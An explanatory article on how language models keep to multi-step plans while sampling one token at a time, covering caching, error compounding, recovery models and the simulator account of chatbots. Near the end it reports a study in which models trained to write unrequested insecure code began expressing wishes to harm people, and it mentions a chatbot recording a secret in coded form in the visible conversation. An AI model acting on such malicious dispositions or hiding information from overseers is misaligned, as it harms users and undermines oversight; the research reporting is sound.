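# How language models keep to a multi-step plan while writing one token at a time

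## What carries over from one token to the next

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. At each step, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the new token joins the text that the network reads at the next step. Language models can nonetheless carry out long tasks in a sensible order and write stories whose endings fit their openings. Something in the process serves the same purpose as a human writer's plan, and where it could be located depends on what the model keeps from one token to the next.

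Suppose a model is writing a story about Ruth, a bookkeeper who discovers that her late employer's will is a forgery. She puts the proof in her handbag and plans to speak up at the funeral dinner, three pages later. Ruth is a character, meaning any person or agent whose words and actions the model writes, including the assistant in a chat product. Three pages is roughly a thousand tokens, so the model makes about a thousand random draws between Ruth's decision to speak up and the moment she does.

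### One step of generation

The cycle that produces each token runs as follows.

1. A fixed program cuts the text so far into tokens. All the text the network can read at this point, including what it has written itself, is the context.
2. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at each token position and each layer are its activations.
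3. From the top layer's activations at the last position, it computes one score for every token in the vocabulary.
4. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
5. The program draws one token (this is sampling), adds it to the context, and the cycle begins again.

Each layer does some of its computation on one position at a time and uses attention to move information between positions. At each position the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys to get a score for each position, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In the models discussed here, a position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer architecture behind nearly all current language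 models, enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero.

A model that conditions each token on all the earlier ones is autoregressive. The probability it gives to a whole text is a product:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*KV Cache Recycling to Expand Usable Context Capacity in Low Parameter LLMs* (2025) writes the probability of a continuation of a given prompt as the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens. This equation is an identity of probability theory and holds for any distribution over texts, including one over tightly plotted novels. Drawing one token at a time from the right conditional probabilities yields the same texts, equally often, as drawing whole texts at once. So writing one token at a time does not by itself make a text less well planned. The difficulty is getting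 the conditional probabilities right, since the correct probability of a token sums over every way the text could continue after it. Whether small mistakes in these probabilities accumulate over a long text is a separate, long-standing question.

The softmax has one setting that matters for everything about randomness, the temperature T. With zᵢ for the score of token i:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

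Suppose the text reads "Ruth put the letter in her" and there are only three possible next tokens: "handbag" with a score of 2, "pocket" with 1 and "desk" with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score, which changes the probabilities to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and at a setting of zero programs simply pick that token every time (greedy decoding). Many programs also exclude unlikely tokens before they draw. For instance, *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared greedy decoding with two ways of sampling at temperature 0.7, one drawing from the 50 most likely tokens and the other from a set that holds 95% of the probability.

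### What "recomputing from the context" means

People often describe a language model as starting afresh at every token, with only the text to go on. This is correct as a statement about information. The network's weights stay fixed while it writes, so the same text gives the same activations, whether the model generated that text or a person typed it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, use the fact that the state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. They also prove a converse. For almost every setting of the weights, two different texts lead to different activations at the last token, and in billions of comparisons on six models they found no two texts that collided. The activations therefore hold the whole text, at least in principle, and given the weights they hold nothing besides. (That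 an algorithm can recover every word from them does not mean that the network makes use of every word.)

The cache saves computation but adds no information that the text lacks. To compute attention for a new token, the network needs only that token's query, but it needs the keys and values of all earlier positions. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the network has already computed those keys and values at previous steps, so the program can store them in a cache and reuse them instead of recalculating them at every step. *Prompt Cache* (2023) notes that this reuse does not affect accuracy, because earlier positions never depend on later ones.

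Rounding on real hardware complicates this slightly. Chodavarapu and Xu ran three small open models on school mathematics problems with and without the cache, using the common 16-bit arithmetic. The two versions round in a different order, and their texts diverged at some point in every case, even under greedy decoding. The differences in tokens disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. A rounding error can change which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied, and the result doesn't suggest that such errors carry anything like a plan.

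"Starting afresh" is misleading as a description of the computation, though, because the network cannot reread the old text in light of the new. The activations at "handbag" reflect the story only up to that word, and they are the same whether the program fetches them from the cache or recomputes them. If the network inferred something there about what Ruth is going to do, that inference stays unchanged, and attention makes it available to positions three pages later.

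Experiments confirm that models can use this route. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the experimenters injected known concepts into the cache by adding vectors to the activations, which is called steering, and turned the steering off before questioning the model. The injected concepts remained detectable, though the signal was sometimes so faint that it showed in the intermediate layers but standard tests on sampled answers missed it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise reports that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations and tell them apart from the text. Because both experiments added something to the activations that was not in the text, they are good evidence that computation at later positions can use information from earlier ones, but much weaker evidence about what information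 it uses when nobody intervenes.

If the text determines the activations, the only new information at each step comes from the random draw of the next token, apart from anything a user or software tool adds to the context. In the letter example, the draw adds only about 1.2 bits on average at temperature 1, about 0.6 at temperature 0.5, and none under greedy decoding.

Chance enters only when a token is sampled, not while the network computes its activations. If the story so far supports equally well that Ruth speaks at the dinner and that she loses her nerve, the activations can represent both outcomes but cannot pick one at random. Unless the weights and the wording already favor one outcome, the choice stays open until a sampled token settles it.

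The game of Hangman makes the point measurable. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, asked four open models to host the game, which means thinking of a word and answering guesses about its letters. After four turns they split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether the secret was this or that word that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the alternatives. When the models could read only the public conversation, they passed in 2 to 12% of games. These were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and in this condition the software threw that text away after each turn. When it kept the text in the context, the pass rate rose to between 82 and 98%. (Keeping it is not always enough. With the models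 playing a patient who has a hidden illness, one of the four passed only 16% of the time even so.)

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model cannot keep a secret word consistent using only the public conversation. If two words fit the transcript, a model that reads only the transcript gives the same distribution of answers whichever word is the secret, so it cannot be right about both. The proof does not rule out a network whose weights lead it from the same opening to the same word every time, which would stay consistent without storing anything. The low scores indicate that these models did not do so reliably, but nothing in the architecture forbids it. This gap matters for plans because a story with many clues narrows the possibilities far more than an invitation to play Hangman does.

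### What a later position cannot read

Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe two channels that carry information between positions. Through attention, a layer's output at one position reaches the next layer up, at that position and all later ones. The other channel is the written token, which is chosen using the top layer's output and then fed into the bottom layer at the next position. Only the token carries information from higher layers back to lower ones, and a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits.

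If a 40-layer network concludes in layer 30, at the word "handbag", that the dinner will bring a disclosure, only layers 31 to 40 can read that conclusion at later positions. Layers 1 to 30 can work towards it again from the same text, but they can't start from it unless the model writes it out. Revision is also limited. Later positions can read a stored result any number of times and from any distance, but anything they build on it sits at least one layer higher. After at most ten such steps, no layers are left, and the model can build further only by writing a token.

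A small experiment by Tirosh and colleagues shows the limit. They trained two-layer Transformers to track five objects through a series of shuffles. A standard model with a large training budget could track them through up to 6 shuffles, but did no better than chance at 12 or more. A model of the same depth that also received its own previous output probabilities as input, and so could pass more information from its output back to its first layer, succeeded at every length up to 16. They also cite Biran and colleagues (2024), who studied questions that take two steps of recall. Some models produced the first answer in too late a layer to complete the second step, and feeding that result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the failures.

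Large models have many more than two layers, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps in a Transformer has to pass through written text, which serves as working memory. Planning to have Ruth speak at a dinner may take very few sequential steps, so the layers may be enough. A plan that the model has to revise repeatedly as events unfold is more likely to need writing down.

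### Three ways a plan can last

Ruth's intention could survive the three pages as a written plan. The story may state that she would wait for the dinner, or a chain of thought before the story may set out the plot. Hidden reasoning can also hold a written plan. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, describes this reasoning as generated content, like the answer that follows, and has programs pass it back in later turns. The software around the model then determines how long the reasoning remains available. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* told developers that the service removed earlier reasoning from what the model saw in subsequent turns. Under the rules for Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's *preserved thinking*, reasoning stays valid as long as the program leaves the conversation before it unchanged, and a program may also replace a long history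 with a summary. A written plan can therefore be lost because of how the software manages the conversation, independently of anything the network does.

The intention could also last as a latent plan. This is a representation in the model's activations of something it will write later, and it influences what the model writes before then. In that case, the network forms a representation of the disclosure while processing the handbag sentence, and later positions use it. Later draws cannot change what the network computed at "handbag", but they can add new positions whose contents compete with it.

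The network may instead store no plan and infer one anew at each step. The forged will, the hidden letter and the approaching dinner are all in the text, and anyone who has read such stories expects a disclosure. If a draw produces one odd word, the network can still infer the same plan from the rest of the text, but it will infer a different plan after a draw that puts Ruth on a train before the dinner.

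Stored and inferred plans are hard to tell apart from outside, because the text is the same in both cases and, when the model runs normally, the text determines the activations. To distinguish them, researchers have to change the activations at earlier positions while keeping the words there the same, then see whether the later words change. A model can also combine the three ways, and probably uses more than one on a long task.

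Two questions remain open. The first is whether the model carries a plan from token to token, with something in the activations at "handbag" that already represents the disclosure and shapes the sentences leading to it. Experimenters have looked for signs of such look-ahead since 2023. The second is whether random sampling breaks the plan, so that one of a thousand draws takes the story in a direction where Ruth never speaks.

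## The argument that errors compound

The concern that one bad step spoils all the later ones came into machine learning through imitation learning, in which a program learns to perform a task by copying an expert. For example, an expert steers a car in a video game, and the program learns to predict the expert's action from the picture on the screen. Training treats each picture as a separate example, but once the program steers for itself, its own actions determine which pictures come next. If the car drifts toward the edge of the road, the screen shows a view that a good driver rarely produces, so the training data contain little about how to get back.

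Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert meets, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. With J for the expected total cost over T steps, the bound is

J(program) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square arises because there are T steps at which the program can make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and a mistake can ruin up to T steps after it. This is a worst case, but some problems reach it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each element of a sequence from the previous one. If the program has an error rate of 1% when it reads the correct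 previous element, it would make an average of one mistake in 100 steps if it always read the correct element. When it reads its own output instead, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy, DAgger. The program drives, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the program trains again on the enlarged data. If ε is now the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches, and the expert could recover from any single mistake with at most u in added loss, the total added loss is at most uTε. For a fixed u, this bound grows only in proportion to T. Acting one step at a time is therefore not enough to make the added loss grow with the square of T. The program must also make mistakes it can't recover from.

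### A model that reads its own words

Language models have the same gap between training and use. In basic training, the network predicts each token of a human text from the human tokens before it. When it generates text, more and more of the context is its own writing. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that early mistakes can grow quickly because they may put the network in states that did not occur in training. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias.

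A model might write that Ruth's letter is in her handbag and then, a page later, through an unlucky draw, have her take it out of a desk. Published novels rarely contain that contradiction by accident, because the author or an editor removes it, so the training data hold few examples of how a story should continue after one. When the contradiction does appear in print, it is usually part of the plot, for example because somebody moved the letter. A model that has learned from such books may therefore invent a thief, which makes the next page even stranger. Spelling mistakes are less of a problem, since the internet is full of misspelled words followed by ordinary sentences.

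Errors would not compound in a model with exactly the right conditional probabilities. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) similarly argues that a large enough network can match its training distribution under ordinary training, so exposure bias is a failure to generalize to other contexts. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) also attributes the problem to the training method rather than the type of model.

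Bengio and colleagues changed the training so that, for each token, the network received at random either the true previous word or one it had produced, with its own words becoming more frequent as training went on. On image captions, a score for overlap with human captions (BLEU-4) rose from 28.8 to 30.6. Feeding in words picked at random from the vocabulary raised it to 29.2, so some of the gain came from disturbing the input in almost any way. Using the network's own words from the start cut the score to 11.2.

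Ranzato and colleagues objected that the coin-flip method keeps the same target word at each position, whatever the network has already written. If the training sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has produced "I took a walk", the method teaches it to write "walk" again. They instead let the network write part of the sentence itself and rewarded it for the quality of the whole sentence. Their approach beat the coin-flip method on summaries, translations and captions.

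*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested how much damage exposure bias does. A 16-layer Transformer continued openings taken either from real Wikipedia articles or from its own output. If errors accumulated, the real openings should have led to better text, and their advantage should have grown with the length of the opening. Across openings of 20 to 60 words, the advantage never exceeded 1% on any of five automatic scores. It rose from 0.2% to 0.8% on one score and stayed flat on the others. Shuffling the words of the real openings did more harm, about 6% at 20 words and 10% at 60, yet the model still wrote fairly good sentences afterwards, an ability the paper calls self-recovery.

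That is decent evidence that the prose doesn't collapse rapidly, but it is little evidence about plots. A score based on word overlap would barely change if Ruth forgot her letter, and 60 words is only a paragraph. The model was also small by today's standards and was trained only on human text, whereas developers now train assistants partly on the models' own answers.

### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, turned the worry into a case against autoregressive language models in general. The usual reference is his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In 2023 he put the argument into a few posts on Twitter, which a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces. Let e be the probability that any one token leaves the tree of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens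 is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The half-life is the length at which this probability falls to one half. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ = 1/2 gives n = ln 2 / (−ln(1 − e)), and because −ln(1 − e) is close to e when e is small,

half-life ≈ ln 2 / e

At e = 1% the half-life is about 69 tokens, and at 0.1% it is about 693. Ruth's story needs about a thousand tokens to get from the handbag to the dinner, so it would get there without an error 37% of the time if e is 0.1%, and 0.004% of the time if e is 1%. LeCun wrote that training can reduce e but never to zero, and that a real solution would have to give up autoregression while keeping the fluency.

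LeCun presented the formula as conditional on errors being independent. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called this "a very strong assumption" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He stated the same condition in a keynote at the AI Action Summit, according to MCnad's *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*. MCnad thinks this assumption is where the argument goes wrong.

Fridman asked LeCun whether the training data might pull the model back toward the truth. LeCun said no, because developers can fine-tune a model on the questions people commonly ask and perhaps cover 80% of them, but there are so many possible prompts that training covers only a tiny fraction, and outside that fraction the model can produce nonsense. His answer is about unusual prompts, but it also bears on long answers, because the text a model has already written becomes part of the prompt for each later token, and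 a few unlikely tokens can make that prompt unlike anything in training.

LeCun's remedy addresses planning as much as error rates. He objects that a language model spends the same computation on every token, however hard the question. He would have a system first form an abstract representation of its answer, then adjust it to minimize the energy, a learned score that is lower when the answer fits the question better. He accepts writing one token at a time after that, with a simple autoregressive decoder putting the finished representation into words.

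Researchers also dispute whether that would avoid the problem. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, points out that the world models LeCun favors, which predict how a situation will develop, also make errors that add up over a long prediction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives lower bounds on error rates without relying on next-word prediction, which suggests that some mistakes would remain after a change of architecture.

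### Constant, independent and permanent

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and lists its assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the text never recovers from an error.

A constant rate is plainly unrealistic. After "She put the letter in her hand-", the next token is almost forced, while the token that decides whether Ruth stands up at dinner is not. But uneven rates don't rescue a long text by themselves. Write hᵢ for the chance that token i is the first to go wrong, given that all the earlier ones were fine. The chance of no error at all is then exactly

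(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) ⋯ (1 − hₙ)

which for small rates is close to exp(−(h₁ + … + hₙ)). Only the total risk matters, not how it is spread. What would help is a total that grows more slowly than the text does. If ten tokens in a thousand carry a 1% risk and the rest carry none, the story survives 90% of the time. In that case errors compound with the number of risky decisions, and a count of tokens is a poor measure of difficulty.

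The assumption that errors are independent fails in two ways, with opposite effects. Errors may cluster in particular texts because some stories are harder than others. Suppose half of all stories have an error rate of 0.1% per token and half have 1.9%, for an average of 1%. About 30% of all stories then reach 500 tokens without an error, against 0.7% if every story had the average rate. An error may also make later errors more likely, as exposure bias predicts, an effect called self-conditioning. This leaves LeCun's probability unchanged, because a text with one error already counts as a failure, but it lowers the chance of recovering from an error.

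Permanence is the last and weakest of the three. Sawtell-Rickson gave the open model Llama 3 the statement that Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple. In one run it continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook. In others it continued with Zuckerberg as head of some other technology company. Telling the model that the statement was factual seemed to make it stricter. These were a few informal trials, but one correction is enough to show that an error need not be permanent. A model writing fiction also shouldn't correct every false sentence, so how much a model should correct depends on the task.

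The phrase "the tree of correct answers" is ambiguous. It could mean all the beginnings that can still be continued into a good answer. Leaving the tree is then permanent by definition, but a mistake the model can still retract doesn't count as leaving, so e may be tiny. Or the tree could contain only texts without any mistake. Then e is larger, but leaving is often harmless. The pessimistic numbers depend on both the larger e and permanence, and neither definition provides both.

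### A chain that can recover

Miranda's alternative is a process with two states, on track and off track. Here, a derailment is any departure from the plan the text had been following, whether or not the text later returns. Let e be the chance that a token derails a text that is on plan, and r the chance that a token brings a derailed text back. If pₙ is the probability of being on plan after n tokens, then

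pₙ₊₁ = (1 − e)pₙ + r(1 − pₙ) = r + (1 − e − r)pₙ

This settles where pₙ₊₁ equals pₙ, at r/(e + r). Each step multiplies the distance from that value by (1 − e − r). A text that begins on plan starts at a distance of 1 − r/(e + r) = e/(e + r), so

pₙ = r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r))(1 − e − r)ⁿ

Both pessimistic results are special cases of this chain. If recovery is impossible (r = 0), it reduces to LeCun's (1 − e)ⁿ. If recovery is only as likely as a new mistake (r = e), adding up the expected number of off-plan steps gives exactly the formula that Ross and colleagues quote from Kääriäinen's example.

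For a derailment rate of 1%, the chance of being on plan depends on recovery as follows.

| Recovery rate r per token | After 100 tokens | After 500 tokens | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The long-run level depends only on the ratio of r to e. In every row of the table, the chance that a 500-token text never leaves the plan is (0.99)⁵⁰⁰, or under 1%. When r is 0.10, detours last ten tokens on average, and a text of that length contains four or five of them. So roughly nine runs out of ten stray at least once but are on plan at the end.

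For most of Ruth's story, it only matters that she is on plan at the end. She can lose her nerve during the soup and regain it by dessert, and the reader may even prefer that. But when a step can't be undone, even a brief departure from the plan matters. If she burns the letter, no later sentence can restore the evidence without cheating. The same is true when an assistant deletes the only copy of a file or sends money to the wrong account. A formal proof is an intermediate case, because one invalid line invalidates the proof unless someone deletes it before handing the proof in.

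Most real tasks probably mix the two kinds of error. Suppose that each token has a 1% chance of derailing the text, but only one derailment in 100 is permanent. The rate of permanent failure is then 0.01% per token, and the half-life is ln 2 / 0.0001, or about 6,900 tokens, some twenty pages of the story. (It is nearer 7,600 if the other derailments recover at 10% per token and permanent ones can occur only while the text is on plan.) LeCun's exponential still applies, but only permanent errors count toward the exponent, so he is still right about a long enough text. How long the text must be depends on the rate of permanent errors, which can't be worked out from the ordinary error rate alone.

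### A formula to test

Miranda proposes testing this by plotting how often a system succeeds against the length of its output and comparing three fits: LeCun's curve, the chain with recovery, and a flat line that ignores length. He is mainly interested in systems with a verifier, a program that checks each step and lets the model go back and try again when the check fails. His example is Lean, software that accepts or rejects formal proofs. A verifier raises r directly, so he thinks the important comparison is between autoregressive models with and without one, not between autoregressive and energy-based models.

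The plot would need careful reading, because a mixture of easy and hard problems also produces a curve that flattens. In the example where 30% of stories survived, the curve flattened even though no story recovered from an error. Running the same problem many times would remove some of this ambiguity, and looking for runs that went wrong and then recovered would remove more.

The May post describes this test but reports no result. In a June draft, *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) asked readers to treat LeCun's formula as "a motivation, not a theorem". He cites 2023 work by Dziri and colleagues for the view that models fail on larger problems because of the number of steps they must combine, not the number of tokens. He guesses that autoregressive models work in practice because the large laboratories have used data, computing power and further training to lower e until the usable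 length, roughly 1/e tokens, exceeds what people need. (Under LeCun's formula, a text of that length has only about a 37% chance of being fully correct.) As circumstantial evidence, he notes that in 2022 a person had to watch almost every step a model took, while by 2026 long multi-step runs had become routine with no basic change of architecture.

He still wants to convert existing language models into energy-based models and see which kind makes fewer errors for the same size, data and computing power. His history of the past four years is consistent with a falling e, but it is about as consistent with models making errors at the same rate and getting better at correcting them.

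## Characters inferred from the text, from 2022

A derailed story can return to its plan only if the plan can still be recovered from somewhere, most obviously the text. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a language model works like a simulator. In this view, the model has no aims of its own but produces characters with aims and beliefs, much as a physics simulation produces storms. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed this into an account of chatbots.

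Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied one part in advance, because the model does not commit to a single character at the start. Many characters fit the opening of a text, and the next-token probabilities reflect all of them. As the text grows, some characters stop fitting and others become more likely.

When Ruth puts the letter in her handbag, she could be a brave woman waiting for the right time to use it, a timid one who will never mention it, or a blackmailer. If on the next page she asks the dead man's nephew what the letter is worth to him, blackmail becomes much more likely. On this account, the model infers her intention from the text again at every token, and the intention can stay open until the text settles it.

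Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network represents these characters internally. Their account covers which texts a model produces and how often, so it doesn't rule out a latent plan. They mainly have in mind base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

### Twenty questions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object, such as a teapot, and answer every question about that object. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the chatbot makes each answer fit the earlier ones without first picking an object. With each answer, fewer objects remain possible.

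Their evidence comes from regenerating a reply. The player gives up and asks what the object was, and the chatbot names a teapot. The player then regenerates that reply from the same point in the conversation. Sometimes the new reply names a different object, such as a watering can, that fits all the earlier answers equally well. If the chatbot had chosen the teapot before the first question, the new reply should have named a teapot too.

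Getting a mixture of teapots and watering cans is evidence that the model had not chosen an object, though its activations may still have favored the teapot. Getting the teapot every time would not show that the model had stored it, because the answers may have left only one likely object, or the software may be using greedy decoding.

A player who never regenerates a reply may not notice anything odd, because a model with exactly the right probabilities would produce the same conversations whether or not it had chosen an object in advance.

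### Averaging over plans

The account has a simple mathematical form. Let s stand for a character or a plan. The probability of the next token is an average over all of them, and each counts in proportion to how probable it is given the text:

P(token | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) · P(token | s, text)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each plan, which depends on how common it was to begin with and how well it predicted the text so far:

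P(s | text) ∝ P(s) · P(text | s)

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which s can be any complete response. That version is true of any model by definition, since every response begins with some token. The formula could be wrong when s stands for something much simpler than a whole text, such as "Ruth is brave".

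Suppose two plans each have a probability of 0.5. In plan A Ruth speaks at the dinner, and in plan B she loses her nerve. The text so far reads "Ruth reached for her", and the next token is either "handbag" or "glass". The probability of "handbag" is 0.6 under plan A and 0.3 under plan B, so the model gives it 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.

If the program draws "handbag", the probability of plan A rises to 0.30/0.45, or 67%. If it draws "glass", it falls to 0.20/0.55, or 36%. The first happens 45% of the time and the second 55%, so the average afterwards is 0.45 × 67% + 0.55 × 36% = 50%, exactly where it started. The same holds for any plan and any set of tokens x, because

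Σₓ P(x) · P(A | x) = Σₓ P(A) · P(x | A) = P(A)

So random draws favor neither plan on average, but they shift the odds within individual stories. After two "handbag"-type draws in a row, plan A has a probability of 80%, and the model then writes more sentences that fit a brave Ruth. After twenty such choices, one plan typically has a probability of about 98%. Half of all stories end up with each plan, and only chance in the early draws decides which. At later steps, the model can't distinguish an accidental clue from a deliberate one, since both are just words in the context.

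A text drawn from the exact formula is always one that some single plan could have produced, because each token drawn changes the probabilities for the next one. Averaging the probabilities therefore doesn't blend the characters.

### When the balance fails

The average stays at 50% only if the program draws tokens with the probabilities the model computed, which means using a temperature of 1. At any other temperature, the draws favor one of the plans, as the handbag example shows.

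| Temperature | Chance of "handbag" | Average probability of plan A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 0% | 36.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 48.5% |
| 1 | 45% | 50% |
| 2 | 47.5% | 50.8% |

Greedy decoding always picks "glass", the more likely token. If ten such choices come up in a row, the probability of plan A falls below 0.4%, and Ruth stays silent in every run, even though the two plans started out equally likely. Plan B wins because it is more predictable at this point, giving its most likely token a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for plan A's. A lower temperature may therefore make each story more consistent while also changing which stories the model writes.

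The balance also fails for text that the model didn't sample. A user can type anything, and the model still treats it as evidence. Shanahan and colleagues point out that users can lead a chatbot, on purpose or by accident, to play a part quite different from the one its designers intended.

Real models also only approximate the formula, which assumes that a model weighs every clue correctly, including clues it wrote itself. Yan and colleagues found cases where a model fails to do this.

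### Plans that settle as the text grows

Yan and colleagues ask why earlier studies had mostly found signs of planning over short distances. If training teaches a model to average over whole responses, its activations should contain a good deal of information about much later text. They suggest that a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to a model, which has learned its own version of the language. Many responses then seem to fit, and the model defaults to what is common in general. As the model writes more of its own text, the prompt's requirements have more influence, so the plan shifts and then settles.

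The first experiment used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Each model had to guess the heights of random adults in the United Kingdom, writing 60 numbers in a row. It did this 69 times, with greedy decoding and a different starting height each time. The experimenters then fitted a linear formula that predicted a later number from the activations at an earlier comma.

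The activations predicted nearby numbers much better than distant ones, as the earlier studies had found. But predictions at a fixed distance of eight tokens, which reaches the third number ahead, improved as the list grew longer. The share of the variation that the formula captured (R²) rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and nearly 1.0 for Qwen.

This result is consistent with a plan that settles, but there are other possible explanations. Under greedy decoding, the starting height determines the entire list, so the activations always contain enough information to work out the later numbers. R² measures how well a linear formula can extract them. Extracting them would become easier if the models started repeating a pattern, as small models often do under greedy decoding. Some of the fit could also be accidental, since there were 69 lists and more than 3,500 activation values to choose from, although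 the method penalizes complicated formulas. The experiment also didn't change any activations, so it can't show that the information in them caused the later numbers.

In a second experiment, the experimenters could compare the model's output with a right answer. They drew 64 numbers from a bell curve with a known mean and asked the model to continue the list with 64 more. Then they showed the model only the 64 numbers it had written and asked it to continue again. They used seven means from −50 to 50 and repeated each condition 100 times.

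Llama took time to settle, although 64 samples leave so little doubt about the mean that an exact predictor would not need to. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, and later numbers drifted back towards 10. After it read its own list, its first number averaged 9.4. When the true mean was 0, the first number averaged −9.6 before it read its own list and −2.7 after.

The pattern was less consistent in the other conditions. Llama's first number moved away from the true mean on its own lists when the mean was 30 or −30, and for Qwen none of the seven differences between the two kinds of list was statistically significant. The results support the conclusion that a small model can misread the evidence at the start and do better later. Only one model's results, and only in some conditions, support the more specific explanation that the model reads its own writing more accurately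 than other people's.

Self-conditioning on errors is similar to this settling but less desirable. In both cases, the model uses its own output as evidence of what kind of text it is writing.

### Secrets that the text leaves open

The Hangman test by Baldelli and colleagues, in which models that could read only the public conversation passed in 2 to 12% of games, looks like a plain failure to follow the rules. But a model that applied the averaging formula perfectly would do about as badly. Suppose k words fit the letters so far and are equally likely. To pass, the model has to name one of them, confirm it and reject all the others, and each branch is a fresh draw that can't see the rest. Its chance of passing is

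(1/k) · (1 − 1/k)ᵏ⁻¹

which is about 8% for five words and 4% for ten. The low scores are therefore what the simulator account predicts, even for a model that makes no mistakes. They don't confirm it, because a model that said yes to every word would fail as well. Baldelli and colleagues do separate the kinds of failure. A model can confirm the word it named and another one besides, deny its own word and confirm a different one, or deny them all. They count it separately if the model gives the word away during the game.

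In a single conversation, the perfect model would never be caught, but it would have to keep checking that at least one word still fits everything it has said, and weigh all the words that do. Once the model has written "teapot" in a private note, it only has to check its answers against that word. The same would be true if the model were writing a mystery and had to hide who forged the will for two hundred pages. It could leave the forger undecided, but the clues would then have to keep fitting at least one suspect, which is far easier if the model has named the forger in a note.

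The note has to contain the choice itself. Baldelli and colleagues also tested four existing memory systems, which save facts from a conversation and search them later, and all four failed. Such systems can retrieve only what someone has recorded. The paper's proposed agents keep private notes on goals and plans, important facts and current inferences. The software puts these notes back into the prompt at every turn, which restored consistency. Keeping the full chain of thought instead soon takes a lot of computation, because it is so long.

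Shanahan and colleagues had suggested much the same remedy in a 2023 footnote. They wrote that the chatbot could record its object in a hidden monologue, or even in coded form in the visible conversation.

### A narrower range of characters

A company that sells an assistant wants it to keep the same character whatever text the model is given. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain how training might achieve this. They work at Anthropic and don't claim the basic idea as their own. A model first learns to write many kinds of characters by predicting text. Post-training, the stage at which developers encourage helpful answers and discourage harmful ones, then refines one of these characters, called the Assistant.

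In this view, each training answer is evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would have given that answer become more probable, and the others less so. This is the same update as with Ruth's handbag, but it changes the network itself, so it carries over to every later conversation. According to Anthropic, the model's performance of the Assistant is pure role-play before this stage, and the basic picture stays the same afterwards.

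The best behavioral evidence comes from training with surprising side effects. Researchers trained models to write code with security holes that users hadn't asked for, and the models began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues attribute the difference to what the code implies about its author. Somebody who hides a flaw without being asked is probably malicious, or at least sarcastic, while somebody who supplies one on request is just following instructions.

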